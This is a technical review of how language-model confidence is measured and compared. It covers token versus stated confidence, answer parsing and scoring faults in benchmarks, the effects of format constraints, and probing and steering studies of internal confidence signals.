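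Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared token confidence and stated confidence on MMLU questions in English and 16 African languages. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token confidence in the African languages but not in English. However, the two signals came from separate prompts that could produce different answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the confidence signal as Kim and Kang's does.

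In base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the AUROC shift averaged 0.137 and went in both directions. The generating prompt gave the higher token AUROC in only nine of 20 settings. Many base-model replies were not in the requested format, and for Ministral-3-8B only 12 percent were usable, so the comparison with the tuned models is rough. Training on conversations may make a model more likely to answer a bare question with a full sentence.

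Larger tuned models were no more stable. The AUROC shift was between 0.269 and 0.295 in three Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and 0.202 in Ministral-3-14B. Kim and Kang used greedy decoding throughout and marked answers by string matching. They did not test closed models, long answers or reasoning before the answer. Current reasoning models could behave differently, and outside testers can't read the token probabilities of many of them.

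### The earlier dispute over which signal is better

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 appear to conflict. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was poor at identifying errors and that agreement among samples did better. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that token probabilities were more accurate and that models have difficulty expressing their internal confidence.

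Tian and colleagues couldn't read token probabilities in the closed models, so their "label probability" is the agreement among ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning. Kim and Kang's review of earlier work describes the context for this measure as a bare question, but the prompt that Tian and colleagues print tells the model to give only a short guess. That kind of instruction greatly improved token ranking in the ablation, and grouping by meaning removes most of the competition between wordings. So a badly chosen context probably doesn't explain why stated confidence did better.

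Stated confidence was better mainly in calibration, though. For ChatGPT on SciQ, a set of science questions, ECE fell from 0.256 with label probability to 0.065 when the model stated probabilities for four guesses. The area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers, hardly changed, from 0.752 to 0.763. For Claude 1, label probability had the larger area on both TriviaQA and SciQ.

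Xiong and colleagues put more weight on ranking. With GPT-3.5, agreement among five sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for a single stated confidence. They also compared stated confidence with the probability of the key answer tokens in GPT-3, using prompts that asked for confidence. Averaged over their five datasets, token probability had an AUROC of 0.625 against 0.542 for stated confidence with a prompt for several guesses, and 0.554 against 0.503 with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Token probability did better with both prompts, but neither signal was good.

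Ni and colleagues also read token probabilities in a prompt that asked for confidence, but their models could only add "certain" or "uncertain" to the answer. The score, called alignment, is the share of questions on which the model was certain and right or uncertain and wrong. To turn token probabilities into the same two categories, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best alignment on a separate set of questions with known answers. The stated labels had no such adjustment. A useful baseline, which follows from the published accuracies, is to label every answer "uncertain":

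| Model | Every answer "uncertain" | Stated label | Token probability, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.704 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.598 | 0.518 | 0.655 |
| ChatGPT | 0.577 | 0.525 | 0.674 |

For the two open-weight models, tuned token probabilities beat giving every answer the same label by only about 2 percentage points. Most of their large lead over the stated labels comes from a threshold that classified about nine in ten answers as uncertain, which suits models that are wrong 70 percent of the time. Ni and colleagues also report correlations with correctness, which need no threshold. On the same questions, token probability correlated more strongly with correctness for three of the four models, and the stated label did for Mistral.

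The three results are compatible, because a model can state numbers close to its accuracy while its token probabilities, read in a suitable prompt, rank its answers slightly better than those numbers do. Kim and Kang found roughly the same for ranking in the generating prompt, where token confidence led by 0.055. The lead is much smaller than you would expect from the claim that models "know" but cannot say, and it compares the best of three contexts for token confidence with a single prompt for stated confidence. A fair test would put similar effort into eliciting both.

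Stated confidence and token probability may also measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence draws mainly on activity after the answer, not on the activity that produces the answer's first token. Token probability is only one possible baseline. Another is a probe of internal activity, and Cacioli reports that such probes discriminate better than stated confidence in small models.

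Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies that compare stated confidence with a probability-based signal. For four of the 15 methods used, the studies don't state the exact context of the probability-based signal. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the prompt and decoding that produced the answer, the full text before the scored answer, the exact string scored, and the method of combining token probabilities. They also ask for the correctness rule, the calibration estimator, a ranking metric alongside ECE, and an interval for the difference between the signals. If the tester supplies the answer, the report should also include its source and wording.

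No context is neutral, so one suggestion is to choose the one that matches the use. A system that decides whether to show its own answer should measure the token score and set its threshold in the prompt that produced the answer. The same answers had an average score of 0.732 in the prompt that generated them and 0.149 after a bare question, so a threshold of 0.5 chosen in the generating prompt would reject most of them after the bare question.

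## Parsing and scoring: when the evaluator loses the answer

The score a reply gets also depends on how the evaluator reads it. Suppose the right option in a science question is C and the model replies "Both A and C mention light, but only C explains the growth. Answer: C, not A." Common methods handle this reply differently:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the first character | B, from "Both" |
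| Take the last letter that stands alone | A |
| Match the pattern "Answer:" plus a letter | C |
| Match the same pattern, with an eight-token limit on the reply | Nothing, because the reply stops at "but" |
| Constrain the output to one letter | Whichever letter is most probable before any reasoning |
| Ask a second model to judge the reply | C, if the judge is competent |

To constrain output, the software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero during decoding, so the model can only write a valid value.

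Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured several of these effects separately. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. Verma also scored one saved set of replies using three different patterns for extracting the answer. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37 percent, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87 percent. A looser pattern that looked for equals signs and phrases such as "final answer" gave 54.59 percent, because it often picked up intermediate results.

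Patterns also contain assumptions about language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a 2025 study of multilingual tests, describes a number extractor that treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it could read the German "1.500" (fifteen hundred) as 1.5.

A model used as a judge handles varied wording better than pattern matching does, but only if the model is capable enough. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) compared several scorers with reference labels for replies to MMLU questions. Pattern matching agreed with the labels 88.1 percent of the time, a 14-billion-parameter judge 98.6 percent, and a 0.6-billion-parameter judge only 50.2 percent. The labels came from another model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5 percent of a sample.

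### A reasoning prompt with a first-character scorer

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows how a reasonable prompt and a reasonable scorer can fail together. Its main results cover five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, tested on five datasets with five versions of each prompt and 500 questions per combination. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, four of the prompt versions led straight to an answer. The fifth told the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.

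The scorer took the first character of the reply as the answer if it was a valid letter. Otherwise it looked for a letter alone on a line. Replies to the fifth prompt tended to open with words such as "The" or "Let" and give the answer within a sentence, so the scorer marked most of them wrong. The researchers then tried two repairs. One searched the saved text for phrases such as "the correct answer is C". The other added "Final answer:" to the saved text and had the model choose A, B, C or D as the next letter.

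| Model | Mean of four direct prompts | Reasoning prompt, first character | Text search | Constrained letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| Mean | 0.796 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

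With the first-character scorer, all five models scored below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, which alone suggests a scoring fault.

Karmakar and Chatterjee report that the text search recovered 93.8 percent of the lost accuracy and the constrained letter 102.7 percent. Recovery here means

$$R = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{collapsed}}{\text{baseline} - \text{collapsed}}$$

and it exceeds 100 percent whenever the repaired score is above the baseline. The baseline is the average over four other prompts, not an upper limit. Gemma 3 4B has the highest recovery, 116 percent, but its accuracy varied by 0.370 across those four prompts. For the average to be 0.705, the best of them must have scored at least 0.797, which is more than the repaired 0.786. Measured against its best direct prompt, Gemma recovered at most 98 percent. In other models, reasoning may have helped a little, and differences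 of one or two points on 500 questions could be chance. The two published averages also come from different calculations. Averaging the five models' percentages in both cases gives 95.3 and 102.7.

The text search gives clearer evidence that the evaluator lost answers already present in the replies. Getting the constrained letter required running the model again, which could produce an answer the original reply never reached. This matters for Qwen2.5 7B, which sometimes repeated "B. B. B." or hit the 256-token limit. Its constrained score of 0.896 shows that it could answer the questions, but some of those letters may depend more on the question than on the damaged reasoning.

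A similar fault may have affected another of the paper's findings. Across ten models, size did not predict how much accuracy varied between the four direct prompts. The most variable was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a range of 0.916 on SST-2, which asks whether film reviews are positive or negative. Its worst prompt therefore scored at most 0.084, when guessing would get about half right. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, which a reasoning model could easily use up before reaching its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee treat the range as a lack of robustness, but lost answers seem a likelier cause.

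### Confidence replies without a readable number

After each answer, a follow-up request asked for confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and the model had eight tokens to reply. The parse rate is the share of these replies in which the parser found a number. For Mistral 7B it collapsed under one wording of the original question, although the confidence request never changed:

| Dataset | Affected wording, decimal requested | Affected wording, percentage requested | Other three direct wordings, decimal requested |
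|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.002 | 0.324 | 0.940–0.988 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.046 | 0.134 | 0.346–1.000 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.366–0.994 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.206 | 0.776 | 0.954–1.000 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.424 | 0.642 | 0.286–0.996 |

The paper gives no examples of the failed replies. On the multiple-choice sets, the affected wording included an instruction to answer "with only the letter of the correct option", and the model may have kept following it. The model may also have started a sentence that the eight-token limit cut off before the number. Neither explanation would mean that Mistral 7B can't state a confidence, since it did so nearly every time under some other wordings.

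Token confidence also depended on how it was scored. One definition uses the raw probability that the first token is the chosen letter. The other divides that probability by the total for all valid letters. If "C" has a probability of 0.30, the other letters share 0.02 and "The" has most of the rest, the raw confidence is 0.30 and the normalized one is 0.94. Normalizing removes the effect of how likely the model was to open with a letter rather than another form of reply, which also distorted token confidence after a bare question. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the two versions of ECE differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones.

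### What dropped replies can hide

Most evaluators leave unreadable replies out of their confidence figures. If a share $r$ of the replies parse and a share $s$ of those are at the top of the scale, the true share at the top can lie anywhere in the range

$$rs \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; rs + (1-r)$$

If 70 percent of replies are parsed and 90 percent of those are at the ceiling, the share of all replies at the ceiling is between 63 and 93 percent. The tester can report 90 percent only by assuming that the unparsed replies were at the ceiling just as often, which the parsed replies can't confirm.

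The assumption fails if a model tends to express doubt in words. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. It writes 95 after every right answer and after 10 wrong ones, and "I'm really not sure" after the other 30. A parser that accepts only digits keeps 70 replies, all of them 95. Among these, accuracy is 86 percent, ECE is 0.09 and AUROC is 0.5, so the model seems fairly well calibrated but unable to detect its errors. If the tester instead keeps all 100 replies and ranks "I'm really not sure" below 95, AUROC is 0.875.

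Dropping replies that can't be parsed doesn't bias AUROC if parsing failure is unrelated to confidence among the right answers and, separately, among the wrong ones. This is true even if wrong answers lose their confidence numbers more often than right ones, as could have happened in Cacioli's seven-model study. Accuracy and ECE also require right and wrong answers to be dropped at the same rate, because unequal rates change the mix of answers that remain.

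Evaluators also differ in how they score lost answers. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, replaces a missing answer with a random option. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable replies out of its accuracy figures because it attributes them to the models, but that seems like a reason to count them as wrong. Suppose 90 percent of the replies to a four-option test parse and 80 percent of those are right. Accuracy is 80 percent if the remaining replies are dropped, 72 percent if they are counted as wrong, and 74.5 percent on average if they are replaced with random options.

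### Overconfidence that parsing does not explain

Karmakar and Chatterjee's results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, withstand these objections. The five models got between 16 and 29 percent of the questions right. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and was 25 to 60 points above their token confidence.

These averages include only prompts with a parse rate of at least 0.80. Even if a fifth of the replies were missing and all of them would have given a confidence of 0, the smallest gap between stated confidence and accuracy would still be about 43 points. The scorer may also have missed some right answers, because with options A to J it counts a reply that starts "I think" as option I. But even if true accuracy were twice the measured figure for every model, stated confidence would still exceed it by at least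 31 points.

Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the gap by less than 10 points in four of the five models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap fell from 60 to 32 points, but only one prompt version had enough readable replies. The finding is specific to hard questions; on the four easier datasets, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token confidence, and sometimes better.

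### Larger models and agents

Larger models usually follow format instructions better, but not always. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. Llama 3 70B broke the format on more than 60 percent of open-ended mathematics problems, and pattern matching understated its accuracy by 30 points. Scoring can also be inaccurate when the parse rate is high. Qwen3 32B lost 24 points on multiple-choice questions, even though nearly all of its replies parsed, because the program found an answer but failed to match it to the right option. This dropped the model by about 18 places in the ranking.

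Frontier models had similar trouble in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test based on linguistics olympiad problems. The scorer compares answers by position, so one missing line can make every later answer count as wrong. Better parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1, but did not change the scores of runs that were already in the right format.

Parsing can also succeed almost always when the answer is a single letter and the evaluator has a fallback. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a model to extract answers, with pattern matching for those the model missed, and obtained a valid answer from 99.9 percent of about 102,000 replies.

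An evaluator can lose an answer at more points when it tests agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer-service test in which the grader runs only when an episode formally ends. A general-purpose agent often finished its conversation without triggering that ending, so the grader scored 51 percent of its episodes and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Grading every episode raised the agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed a 13-point gap to an agent built for the test.

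Part of that gain is open to dispute, because many of the tasks only require looking something up. An agent passes these tasks under the test's own rule if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller gain is harder to dispute, because Liu found the required change among the agent's actions in each newly passed episode.

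Strict graders can also reject good work that their designers did not foresee. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that correcting eight faulty tasks and removing a ninth raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78 to 95 percent. Many of the faults had gone unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20 percent. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 percent of that programming benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, and so at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

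Evaluator faults can also raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a judge in WebArena, a web-browsing test, that accepts an empty reply on some tasks. Because faults can move scores in either direction, we can't blame a low score on the evaluator without checking the replies or logs.

### Do required formats lower performance?

If free text is hard to parse, an evaluator can demand a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each value in a labelled field. This can reduce accuracy, though asking for the format seems to lower it more than enforcing the format does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models. Their average accuracy was 61.5 percent with free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 percent when constrained decoding also enforced it. Three recent closed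 models lost little or no accuracy from the request alone. Lee and colleagues had to use a model to judge the mathematics answers, because pattern matching missed correct answers inside the markup and so exaggerated the loss.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the constraint itself can't hurt if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. Blocking invalid tokens changes the probability of the right answer $y^*$ to

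$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z^*} \;\ge\; P(y^*)$$

where $Z^*$ is at most 1. It is the product, over the tokens of the right answer, of the total probability on allowed tokens at each step. The result requires that the right answer fit the format, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Some of the improvement is therefore recovered parsing, which a tolerant scorer like Lee and colleagues' would already have credited. But a constraint can also rule out impossible answers, such as a three-letter reply when the task needs four letters, and this may have helped the constrained repair in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study.

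The size of the required format also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), a long JSON template cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89 percent. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model on a similar test, but their template had only two fields, for reasoning and answer. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that hit the token limit. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high and no replies cut short.

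Fan attributes the loss to formatting competing with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. But Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate without the template, so the only evidence that they differ in spare capacity is the loss that this difference is meant to explain. There is better support for the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely before it formats its answer. This raised Haiku's accuracy with JSON from 54 to 82 percent, and Lee and colleagues recovered most of their losses in the same way.

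For stated confidence, an evaluator could likewise let the model reason and answer freely, then constrain only the confidence score to be a number. Every score would then parse. But a model that would otherwise have written "I'm really not sure" must output a number, and if that number is 95, the constraint has removed the only sign of doubt in the reply.

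## Information inside the model and the ability to state it

A better parser can recover only what the model wrote. Anyone with the model's parameters can also record the internal activity behind the reply, which often separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stated number does. Researchers then tend to write that the model "knows" when it is wrong. That phrase can mean four different things:

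- The information is decodable: a separate program can predict from the model's activity whether the answer is right.
- The model uses it: changing that activity changes what the model goes on to do.
- The model can report it: under some feasible protocol, stated confidence reflects it.
- The model reports it by default: stated confidence reflects it when someone simply asks for a number.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails, so they need separate evidence.

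### Training and testing a probe

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen3-1.7B the list has 2,048 entries. To train a probe, a researcher records this list, $h$, at one layer and one token for many questions, marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

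comes as close as possible to the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. This step is essential, because with 2,048 weights and 600 training questions a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

A probe can score well on new questions just by detecting how difficult they are. If a model usually fails on obscure films, the probe only needs to detect that a question is about an obscure film, and a program given only the question could do the same. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activity recorded before the model began its answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and they did better than stated confidence. This transfer makes it unlikely that the probes relied on a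 quirk of one dataset. But because they use only activity from before the answer, they must give the same score to every answer sampled for a question, right or wrong, so at best they estimate how often the model succeeds on that question.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured how much of a probe's success the question alone can explain. The 784 test questions include obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting recent dates. Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that used only the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correctness beat the best classifier by 2.4 percentage points on all questions but trailed it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. The 2.4-point lead is slightly inflated because Kazei took the probe's best result from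 29 layers. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe led by 21 to 25 points on samples from two other datasets, and it kept about four-fifths of its margin over always guessing the more common label when the dataset was switched. Two small models can therefore differ greatly in how much they encode about their own correctness, and raw probe scores don't show this difference.

A probe may also succeed because of its own training. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), linear probes picked the right option more often than the models did. The models may have had the right answer internally and written another. But the probes had learned from an answer key, so they may also have found patterns that the models never used.

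*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a check for this. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on random labels and subtracts its score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

One of their tasks was to label words by part of speech, and in the control each word kept one random label throughout. A probe can do well on such labels only by memorizing them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike the real task, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control. The check also adds little when each question appears only once. A probe can't predict random labels on new questions, so it scores at chance on the control, and selectivity gives the same information as the original score.

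A control aimed at the suspected shortcut is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. The equivalent control for confidence would be to shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among questions of the same topic and difficulty. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

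### Probes against stated confidence

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared probes with stated confidence in five open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence before answering and again afterwards. Kale trained linear probes on the model's internal activity at the end of both confidence requests, using 60 percent of 1,800 questions in each domain, and tested them on the rest.

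Waiting for the answer costs more than twice as much computation, so Kale also trained a predictor to anticipate the later probe. This method, future confidence distillation, takes the probability $t_i$ that the after-answer probe gives for question $i$ and fits a predictor $D$ to reproduce it from the activity before the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left(D(h_{\text{pre},i}) - t_i\right)^2$$

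The AUROC values, averaged over the five models, were:

| Domain | Probe before answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after answer | Lead of after-answer probe over stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.07 |

The after-answer probes also had a lower ECE than stated confidence, by 0.17 in factual recall, 0.18 in logic and 0.06 in mathematics. This comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled answers how often the models were right, while the models had no such labels for adjusting their stated confidence. A simple rescaling of stated confidence on the same labels might have closed much of the gap. The probes' lead in AUROC is harder to dismiss because rescaling can't change it, but some of it may come from question difficulty. Probes of this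 kind transferred between datasets within a domain but did much worse across domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics, so they don't seem to detect one general signal of being right.

The name "future confidence" also promises more than the method delivers. Suppose the after-answer probe gives the true probability that the answer is right, and that the later activity contains everything relevant in the earlier activity. Then the best possible distilled predictor is

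$$E\big[\,P(\text{right} \mid h_{\text{post}}) \,\big|\, h_{\text{pre}}\big] = P(\text{right} \mid h_{\text{pre}})$$

which is exactly what an ordinary before-answer probe estimates. Distillation helps because a probability such as 0.7 is a less noisy training target than a bare "right" or "wrong". It doesn't put any information about the answer into the earlier activity. Kale reports that distilled predictors beat ordinary probes with as few as 25 training examples, but the after-answer probe that supplied their targets had trained on the full set of labels.

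### Where the confidence number comes from

Decodable activity may not affect what the model writes, so researchers test this by changing the activity and observing the reply. Kumaran and colleagues did this mainly in Gemma 3 27B with their ten-category prompt, which shows a question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, the instructions and a final "Confidence:". A token's activity depends only on the text up to that point, so at the line break the model hasn't yet processed the request for a rating. If the model computed its confidence only on request, changing the activity at the line break should not affect the rating.

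In a steering experiment, the researchers took the difference in average activity between high-confidence and low-confidence trials and added it at a single token. Adding it at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. The effect at the final colon peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. In a patching experiment, they replaced the activity at the answer's tokens with average activity, which dropped confident ratings to the lowest category. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence. They also put line-break activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell although the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

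To trace how confidence information reaches the model's report, they blocked attention, which lets a token take in information from earlier ones. With a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed the digit in about 21 percent of trials, against about 10 percent for a control. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed the digit in about 20 percent of trials, with the effect occurring at earlier layers. These results most naturally suggest that the model gathers confidence information from the answer's tokens, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it for the report.

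In most trials, however, the block did not change the digit. With the long categorical prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to information travelling indirectly through more than a hundred tokens of instructions. They consider the stored signal the main route, but not the only one. They also describe the evaluation as automatic, meaning that it happens before the model has any sign that a rating will follow. But the prompt's opening sentence, which comes before the line break, mentions "an answer you previously provided" and may itself trigger an evaluation. The experiments show what happens when a model rereads its answer in this setting, but it is less certain that the same thing happens while the model first writes the answer.

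The steering, patching and swapping results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had a weaker effect. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping pointed to the same position, but averaging out the activity there had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning also carried the information. Only the companies that develop closed frontier models can run such experiments on them.

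The same study found information that was decodable but unused. Probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the token right after the line break, but steering at that token did not change the rating.

### Confidence as a guide to behaviour

A model could also use information about its errors without expressing it in a rating. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options. The models first answered without being able to abstain. The researchers measured confidence in this phase from the option probabilities and, in a separate request, asked for a stated rating. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

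GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7 to 69.1 percent. An increase of 0.1 in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The effect was roughly ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or the topic. In all four models analysed, option probabilities and stated ratings each predicted abstention after allowing for the other. The decision to abstain therefore reflected something that the ratings left out, although a different request might have brought it into the ratings. (The researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions.)

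To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence, but the design makes this effect hard to interpret. They built the steering direction from trials where the best answer beat the abstain option by a wide margin and trials where it won by a narrow one. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when the abstain option scores higher than every answer. Steering along that direction changes the margin that decides whether Gemma abstains, so a large effect is close to guaranteed. Their estimate that 67 percent of the effect was mediated by confidence has the same weakness, because they measured the change in confidence by the change in that margin.

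Confidence in this experiment was also only weakly related to accuracy. As steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5 to 93 percent, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Its option probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62, and a probe of its activity reached 0.59. Confidence can therefore guide a model's behavior even when the model contains little information about its errors.

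In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of the questions at thresholds below 80 and on only 34.4 percent at thresholds above 80. The threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80 percent at a threshold of 100. An evaluator who tried only the first prompt would have recorded that Gemma can't follow such a rule.

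Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for information inside the model that never reaches its stated confidence. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. Among the wrong answers it changed, a probe at the line break predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.614). Stated confidence and token probabilities together scored 0.475, no better than chance. The probe's signal is weak, and it was compared with only one confidence request, which asked about the first answer rather than whether a second would be correct.

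Conversely, a model can report its confidence but fail to act on it. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found that nine models gave higher confidence scores to questions they got right, but did not consistently reason for longer when their scores were low. They then had an outside program use Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores to decide when the model should try again. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3 to 56.9 percent, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Always making four attempts and combining them gave 53.7 percent. Some of the gain may come from feedback, since the program passed the model's stated reasons for doubt on to each new attempt.

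### Separate directions and inflated numbers

A model's stated confidence is often poor, even if the model encodes its chance of being right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) propose that this is because the two lie along unrelated directions in the model's activity. They trained two probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one to predict how often the model solves a question and the other to predict the confidence it states. Both probes worked on test questions in Qwen2.5-7B, and the cosine between their weights stayed below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

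Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than they seem. In a space with about 3,600 dimensions, roughly the width of this model, two random directions typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. And two probes can have perpendicular weights while their outputs agree perfectly. Suppose two units in a layer always have the same value, and one probe reads the first unit while the other reads the second. What matters is the correlation between the outputs, which also depends on how the activity varies, given by its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

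$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional groups of directions and found that the angles between them were close to those between random groups. But these angles also leave out $\Sigma$.

They also report that the directions for confidence and accuracy become opposed when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution, with the cosine between them falling from 0.26 to −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with self-assessment. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning therefore can't have caused the change, though the wording of the request could have.

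Their remedy uses the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question, then steers the model until it states roughly that number. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.351 to 0.033. This result shows that stated confidence is easy to control, but not that the model could have produced the right number itself, because the target came from the probe. The same procedure would work with a target that a separate program computed from the question's text.

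Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise the model's stated confidence. They took confident wrong answers from two 3-billion-parameter models, replaced each with the right answer, and kept the cases in which confidence fell sharply. They traced the fall to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer, or with an unrelated phrase of similar length, lowered confidence about as much as inserting the right one. These components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, whether or not it was correct.

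That conclusion applies only to the cases they kept. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, the tracing led to different components, and none of the top ten overlapped. Those components may well respond to correctness.

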